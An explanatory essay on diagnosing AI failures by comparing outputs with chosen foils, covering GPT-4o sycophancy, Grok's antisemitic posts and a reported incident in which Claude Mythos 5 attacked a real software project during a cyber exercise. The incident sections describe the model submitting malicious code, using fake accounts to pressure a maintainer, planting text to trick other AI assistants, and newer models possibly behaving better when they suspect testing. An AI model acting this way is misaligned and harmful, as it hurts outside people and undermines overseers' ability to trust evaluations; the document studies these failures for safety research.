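The comparison between versions is good evidence that something in the update caused the difference, since the users and their questions were much the same before and after. It is weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the account included no results for versions with a single change removed. Testing each change separately would have provided poor evidence anyway, for the reason in the table above.

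The comparison also can't explain what the two versions had in common. If the older GPT-4o flattered people a little, the new reward doesn't explain why the older version flattered them rather than disagreeing with them. OpenAI would have to look at something both versions went through, such as earlier training on human preferences.

It also doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update rather than holding it back, which is a question about people. According to the same account, the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

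### Grok with and without certain instructions

Changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model, so prompts allow cleaner comparisons. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. In an explanation published on X a few days later, xAI traced the posts to an update, live for 16 hours, in the software that gives the chatbot its instructions. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

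xAI said it had run repeated tests with parts of the instructions removed to find the lines responsible. It named lines that told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. On xAI's account, these led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

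This comparison holds the model fixed, so it can rule out a change in the model as the reason Grok behaved worse that day than the week before. But without published rates, outsiders can't judge how much each prompt line contributed, or whether the lines were harmful only in combination.

"Independent of the model" is also true only for that contrast. Plenty of models could follow an instruction to match the tone of a post and still decline to praise Hitler. To find out why the instructions had this effect on Grok rather than on another model, an investigator would have to hold the instructions fixed and change the model, which is the reverse of what xAI did. The answer might lie in Grok's safety training, and then rewriting the instructions would leave the weakness in place for the next careless prompt. (Whether the prompt or the model deserves the blame is a separate matter.)

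Comparing occasions would also help. Grok must have answered many posts under the same instructions without abusing anybody. If the abusive replies came mostly in threads that were already hateful, as xAI's account implies, the thread explains why Grok was abusive there and not elsewhere.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A much fuller investigation followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards from Anthropic's general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

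In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The other 34 runs are only rough comparison cases because long runs can diverge in hundreds of ways. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) created closer comparisons in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the worst run with altered information. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so the obvious explanation was that it had mistaken a real maintainer for part of the simulation. If that was why it attacked, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that the person was real.

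When a transcript grows too long during a task, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The replays relied on this feature. The researchers produced a summary of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then made nine versions of the summary by adding 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays of each version. In each replay, Mythos 5 continued for up to 50 turns while another AI system made up the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the outside world. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

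With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16.

A lack of evidence therefore doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued rather than stopping, because it still continued the attack when given the evidence. The misleading words in the original summary don't explain it either, since the researchers had already removed them. But every replay began after the model had chosen its target and prepared the code, so the comparison doesn't show whether better information at the outset would have kept Mythos 5 from forming that plan.

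The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is alarming, but the instruction greatly reduced the attacks, while the facts about the maintainer had made no difference.

### Asking the model and watching it work

The replays also produced a comparison between two occasions. Given the same summary, Mythos 5 would say the attack was harmful when asked, but would carry it out when nobody asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in six of the seven models they compared. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which never attacked.

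The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. So before explaining why a model "knew" one thing and did another, an investigator should check that this apparent knowledge doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That is plausible, but the two occasions differ in many ways, including the length of the work and whether the truth would get in the way of the model's goal. One experiment partly separated these differences. In the 25 replays with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same question about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model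 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not justify the change.

Comparing models also helped to rule out incompetence as the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, present in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. If Mythos 5 had argued badly because it lacked ability, less capable Anthropic models should have done worse, but they gave fewer of these arguments. The bad arguments also all supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

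The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model finish its tasks. They admit that their evidence for the role of training is indirect. A direct test would need two versions of the model that differed only in that part of training, and AISI could not make them.

### Why newer models attacked less

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs of each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and looked at the main reasons that the models' written reasoning gave when they held back:

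| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

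Mythos 5 attacked in 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in one run out of 300, but that difference doesn't by itself show that Anthropic fixed the problem. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would respect the limits they had been given. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that suspects such a test may behave well because of the suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

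Separating the two explanations would take the same kind of table as for the chatbot's update, with older and newer models each tested with and without the suspicion that they are being tested. A sentence in the prompt would give Mythos 5 that suspicion, but removing it from a newer model is hard. Selecting the runs in which the model never mentioned a test isn't enough, because whatever made some scenarios look artificial may also have made the attack look like a bad idea. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified it as a test of alignment.

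OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors. Here too, the models differed in more than one way. Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have attacked more freely because it treated the setting as one with no real people in it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

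GPT-5.5 is a worse comparison case than its score suggests. It never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, and it might have gone ahead if the task had been easier. Comparing it with Astra may therefore show more about what each model could do than about why Astra didn't hold back. An investigator should ask why the harm didn't occur in a comparison case before using that case to explain harm elsewhere.

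The test setup can also add an unintended difference. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text it could process before the exercise ended. Some of those runs might have ended in an attack if they had continued, so part of the gap between 8 and 60 percent may be due to the limit rather than the models' inclinations.

### What would have avoided it?

People often ask what change would have prevented a harmful output when they mean to ask what caused it, and the two questions can have different answers. Turning off internet access would have kept Mythos 5 away from the real maintainer, and Anthropic notes that AISI no longer leaves it on by default. This is a good precaution, and AISI argues that a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. But internet access doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in scenarios where Mythos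 5.1 almost never did, since both had the same simulated access.

Lipton illustrates this with a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run, so removing one might stop the smoke only by stopping the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. Similarly, switching off the medicine chatbot would have prevented the dangerous answer without fixing the fault behind it.

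A change can also help without correcting what went wrong. Before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it reduced the sycophancy by editing the model's standing instructions, but that doesn't show that the old instructions were at fault. Similarly, an explicit order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most replays, yet "nobody had told it to leave this person alone" is a weak explanation of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues remark that nobody would think to put an unrelated stranger on the exercise's list of forbidden targets. The lack of an order explains the attack no better than the Queen's failure to put the milk back in the fridge explains why it spoiled, since nobody would have expected either action.

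Some methods search for such changes automatically. In 2024 Ronny Luss and colleagues at IBM published one called CELL, which needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its replies. It replaces parts of the prompt with other plausible wording, sends the altered prompts to the model, and scores how far each new reply departs from the original, for example by contradicting it. It tries to find a slightly altered prompt that gets a clearly different reply within a fixed number of attempts. That prompt serves as the comparison case, and the changed wording is the candidate explanation.

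The score affects which edit the search finds, because it determines which replies count as different. For the medicine chatbot, a search that rewards any contradiction might settle on changing the painkiller to one for which the chatbot says "six", which explains little about the danger. If the score rewards refusals, the search should find that removing the remark about nursing is enough, which agrees with the earlier causal model. An investigator should therefore use a score that rewards the chosen foil, and run both prompts many times in case the new reply occurred by chance.

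A search for safe outcomes can also go wrong by finding an edit that makes the reply look acceptable without changing it. If the woman had not mentioned her sleeping tablets, the chatbot would still have said "eight". That would have been the right answer to the question she asked, but she would have been in as much danger as before.

Editing the prompt may also fail to find the cause when the foil is "two". The chatbot would probably say "two" if the woman's message included the correct limit for the combination. But she was asking because she didn't know the limit, and its absence from her message hardly explains the chatbot's mistake. The cause was a gap in the training text, which stays the same however the prompt is edited.

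## Checking whether a diagnosis depends on the chosen foil

An investigator who has found a cause relative to one foil still has to find out how much the result depends on that foil. Four checks can help. The first two need only more calculations on the same prompt, while the other two require changing something and rerunning the model.

### A near foil and a far one

The first check is to repeat the analysis with one foil that resembles the output, such as "twelve" when the output is "eight", and one that doesn't, such as a refusal.

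Jacovi and colleagues compared foils for a model that read short biographies and chose among 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns, which often reveal a person's gender, and measured how far this weakened the model's preference for its answer over each foil. They calculated the preference as p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)), where the fact is the model's answer. When the model had answered "paralegal", masking lowered the preference by 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, by 1.2 points with "accountant" and by 0.02 points with "composer". About 90 percent of the paralegals in the data were women, while most of the attorneys were men. The model seems to have used gender to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, a similar job, but hardly at all to distinguish them from composers.

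Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a large change in the log odds can barely change a share that is close to 100 percent. Investigators comparing foils should therefore also look at the logit difference for each.

If a cause matters when the foil is "twelve" but not when it is "ten", the diagnosis probably concerns one particular number rather than dangerous doses in general. If it matters when the foil is "two" but not when it is a refusal, both results may be right, but the cause can't be used to explain why the chatbot answered at all. A cause's effect can also reverse when the foil changes. When the model answered "physician", names and pronouns slightly favoured that answer over "professor", but on average they favoured "nurse" over "physician", so they can't explain why the model preferred "physician" to "nurse".

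If nobody has stated a foil, the investigator can combine the explanations for all the reasonable ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for software that acts on explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, the software fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the software ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee. Only two explain why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's: it had a card, and it ranked using its own above borrowing one. Without a stated foil, Winikoff's method includes every part that helps explain at least one valid contrast. An incident report could do the same, as long as it labels each cause with the foil it belongs to.

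### Other wordings of the foil

An investigator who writes a refusal or a warning by hand may choose a sentence the model would never produce. *Hey, wait a minute* (2025), a study of which part of a sentence language models respond to, avoids this problem by sampling several responses from the model. It then compares the responses in every pair by their log-probability per token.

In the medicine case, the investigator could delete the nursing remark, collect 20 refusals, then restore the remark and compare each refusal with 20 sampled replies that give a dose. The investigator would then check whether the suspected cause shifts the model's preference in most of the 400 pairs. If it shifts the preference for refusals like "I can't help with that" but not for ones like "Please ask a pharmacist first", the diagnosis applies to only one kind of refusal, and the two kinds need separate explanations.

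### Moving the output to the foil

The third check is to change the supposed cause and see what the model outputs instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two standard tests of attributions. One blanks out the words that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. The other keeps only those words and measures how much of that probability remains. Neither test records which other token became more likely, and nor does the masking test that Tan and colleagues used.

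Suppose the foil is "two" and the investigator corrects whatever seems to have caused "eight". The result could be any of these:

| The chatbot now says | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| "Eight" | The factor made no difference by itself, or something else compensated for the change |
| "Twelve" | The factor helps to explain the number, but correcting it doesn't remove the danger |
| A refusal | The factor affects whether the chatbot answers, so the causal model is wrong |
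| "Two" | The diagnosis passes this check |

The investigator also needs a control, because almost any edit can change a model's output. If adding a sentence about the medicines changes "eight" to "two", adding a sentence of the same length about the weather should not.

### Fresh cases

A repair that works on the original conversation may work only there. The last check is to try it on new questions that share the supposed cause and on some that don't. If it fails on the questions that share the cause, the diagnosis probably relied on a detail of the transcript. If it also changes the answers to the other questions, the repair affects more than the diagnosed cause.

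Causes can differ even between datasets for the same task. In another experiment, Jacovi and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, clues in the second sentence alone had almost no effect on the preference for "follows" over "contradicts" (−0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1), but on another the effect was 0.505.

Applying a diagnosis to another model is even riskier. Outsiders who can't inspect a commercial model sometimes study an open one that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this practice by deleting sentences from prompts and comparing the effects across models. In every pair of models, agreement was lower on which sentences mattered than on the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451, and the highest was 0.826, for two successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

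### When the foil makes little difference

Naming a foil doesn't always change the explanation. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with and without a foil, from both people and models, using short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. For 100 of these biographies, some people marked the words that explained why the subject was described as, say, a nurse, and others marked the words that explained why the subject was described as a nurse rather than a physician.

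People who were given a foil marked about four words on average, compared with eight for those who were not, but both groups mostly chose from the same words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the profession. That was about as high as the agreement among people who answered the same question.

The researchers then trained three types of model, in three sizes each, to classify the biographies and a set of articles about animals. They scored the words with and without a foil and measured how closely the two rankings matched:

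| Model | Biographies (5 professions) | Animals (8 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

In a test with only two possible labels, positive and negative, the correlation was above 0.99.

These results are a good reason not to assume every plain explanation is misleading, but they don't transfer easily to chatbots. RoBERTa and GPT-2 chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas T5 wrote its label as text, as a chatbot would, and had the weakest agreement. Eberle and colleagues also warn that their labels were few and quite distinct, and suggest foils are more useful for models that generate text.

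A word's contrastive score is roughly its contribution to the fact minus its contribution to the foil. Suppose "hospital" adds 3 to the logit of "nurse" and "nursing" adds 2. If neither word adds anything to "dentist", their scores for "nurse rather than dentist" are still 3 and 2. But if "hospital" also adds 3 to "physician" and "nursing" adds nothing, their scores for "nurse rather than physician" are 0 and 2, so "nursing" now ranks first. Subtracting a foil changes the ranking most when the same words support both the fact and the foil. With only two labels, a word that supports one usually counts against the other, so the subtraction changes little.

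Consistent with this, the study also found that the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. A biography that clearly describes a dentist probably contains little that supports any other profession.

Two foils should give similar explanations if they differ from the fact in the same way, as did the plausible corrections that Tan and colleagues swapped for one another, but a refusal and a correct answer differ from it in different ways. In the invented table of logits, the contributions to "eight" come in the same order with no foil as they do against "Sorry". An investigator who concluded from this that the foil didn't matter would be wrong when the foil is the correct dose.

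There seems to be no direct replication of the 2023 study. In the nearest later work, *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues traced the outputs of GPT-2-type models to sentences in their training text. They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and also by that influence minus its influence on "The boy hurt herself". They expected the second score to point most directly to the training sentences that taught the grammar, because the two test sentences differ only in that grammar. On average, the training sentences that scored as influential were relevant, but they didn't always contain the feature being studied. How many were relevant, and in what way, varied with the feature, model size and scoring method.

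A result in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) suggests that leaving out the foil doesn't make an explanation neutral, because the score being explained can already contain one. Nguyen used the same method to explain the logits of generated tokens and the log-probabilities of those tokens. Over 120 questions, the two resulting rankings of the words in the prompt had a correlation of only 0.57. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so it compares the token with everything the model might have written in its place. The experiment used one small model and short answers.

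### Testing the reasons a model gives

The quickest way to get a contrastive explanation is to ask the model for one. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such explanations by editing the text they referred to.

Each model saw a question, such as which of two films had the director who died later, along with short profiles of four or six candidates. It chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what was missing from that profile. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence that gave a year of death and asked the original question again in a fresh conversation. The model now chose that film and cited the new sentence. (The date was false, but the model's complaint was only that the profile lacked one.)

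One control added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. The other added each of the two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Rastogi also repeated every question unchanged, and all 1,264 answers stayed the same.

The table shows the number of cases in which a model switched to the edited candidate after one edit but not after the other. The last column gives p-values corrected for the study's 12 comparisons.

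| Edits compared | Models and options | Switched only after the first | Switched only after the second | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | First three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 0.02 |
| | Other three models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.00 |
| | First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned candidate | First three models, four options | 17 | 6 | 0.24 |
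| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or at an unmentioned candidate | First three models, six options | 36 | 9 | 0.0008 |

The first row is evidence that the stated reasons had some influence. But in more than nine out of ten of the row's roughly 380 cases, the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence led to the same result. The effect also wasn't significant with the other three models, although that test may have been too small to detect it. The missing facts tended to read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, and the effect was weaker and no longer significant among the pairs closest in fluency.

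The strongest result, in the last row, is unrelated to the content of the reason. An irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile. That candidate may have been the model's second choice, so that any change could switch the decision, but the study couldn't confirm this. Without the controls, the switches would have looked like much better evidence for the models' reasons than they were.

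In 17 percent of the responses that Rastogi could check, an early version of the scoring code mistook the candidate that the model had just rejected for its choice. With that error, six comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four. Code that searches a chatbot's replies for "eight" could make the same mistake with "I can't tell you that eight is safe".

In a pilot, models gave a reason for rejecting a particular candidate in about 21 percent of cases unprompted and 73 percent when asked, so the question may create an explanation that played no part in the choice. About 32 percent of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The same problems could arise when someone asks a chatbot why it didn't refuse.

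Suppose the medicine chatbot says it answered because the woman was a nurse. The investigator can delete that remark, repeat the question in new conversations and count the refusals, then do the same after deleting an equally long remark about her back pain instead. If refusals become equally common in both cases, the chatbot is sensitive to edits, and the test doesn't support its stated reason. If they rise only when the nursing remark is deleted, the remark made a difference, whether or not the chatbot described its reasoning accurately. The investigator can't test a reply such as "I judged that the benefits outweighed the risks" this way, because it doesn't mention anything in the prompt that could be changed.

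Research on other tasks also supports treating a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of records described the same thing, and why. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly related to what drove the decisions. Methods that changed the records and observed the effect on the output were more reliable but took much more computation. Using the models' own explanations to decide which changes to try first reduced that computation by up to a factor of ten.

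Some self-reports seem to be more closely connected to the decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared the internal parts behind models' decisions with those behind their reports about them. The average similarity was 0.34 for models whose reports were faithful and 0.08 for those whose reports were not. But the scores varied so much among the faithful models that a low score wouldn't show that a particular model's report was false.

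### Choosing a foil to get the desired answer

People with a stake in the outcome can use foils to steer a finding without saying anything false. Suppose a developer sells the biography classifier to recruiters, and a critic accuses the classifier of sexism. The developer could reply that masking names and pronouns changed the preference for "paralegal" over "composer" by only 0.02 points. The critic could publish the figure of 10.5 points for "attorney" and leave out that no other foil for "paralegal" exceeded 1.2.

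If a lawyer complains that the classifier labelled her a paralegal, the critic has the better foil, because the correct label was "attorney". Neither figure is enough to show how much the classifier relies on gender in general.

People choose a foil according to their interests, but those interests don't affect the answer once the foil is fixed. If the developer and the critic both test "paralegal" against "attorney" on the same biographies, they should get the same number. They can still disagree about which comparison matters, but they have to defend their choices by pointing to the rules, the complaint or the people affected.

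This defence is much weaker if the investigator chooses the foil after seeing the results. An investigator who tries 20 foils, each with a 5 percent chance of producing a spurious cause, has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one spurious cause if the tests are independent. Rastogi's study follows a better practice by identifying the comparison that the experiment was designed to test, reporting that this comparison failed, and correcting the others for the number of tests.

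A developer who fixes the foil early can still make a self-serving choice, such as deciding in advance to ask only about "twelve". It therefore helps if someone else chooses the second foil, preferably the person who complained.

### A template for the finding

Nguyen proposes that anyone publishing an attribution state five things: the score it explains, what the analysis held fixed, the output, how the model generated it, and which parts of the text could receive credit. The last is easy to overlook. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the credit for the next token, and the user's question received 25 percent. A reader who didn't know that the model's words were eligible could wrongly conclude that the question mattered little.

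A contrastive finding can be almost as short. Here is one for the medicine case, with invented results:

- Fact: the chatbot wrote "up to eight a day".
- Foil: "up to two a day".
- Reason for the foil: the woman's doctor asked why the chatbot didn't give the limit in the prescribing guideline. The team fixed this foil before running any tests.
- Cause and its alternative value: the training text contained almost nothing about this pair of medicines, rather than ten good pages.
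- Test: the developer trained one copy of the chatbot further on ten such pages, and another on ten pages about an unrelated pair. Over 1,000 runs of the woman's question, "two" rose from 3 to 91 percent in the first copy and stayed at 3 percent in the second. On 50 new questions about the same pair, the first copy gave the right limit in 44.
- Result under a second foil: against a refusal, the cause made no difference. Both copies refused in 1 percent of runs, as the original did, so the gap in the training text doesn't explain why the chatbot gave a dose at all.
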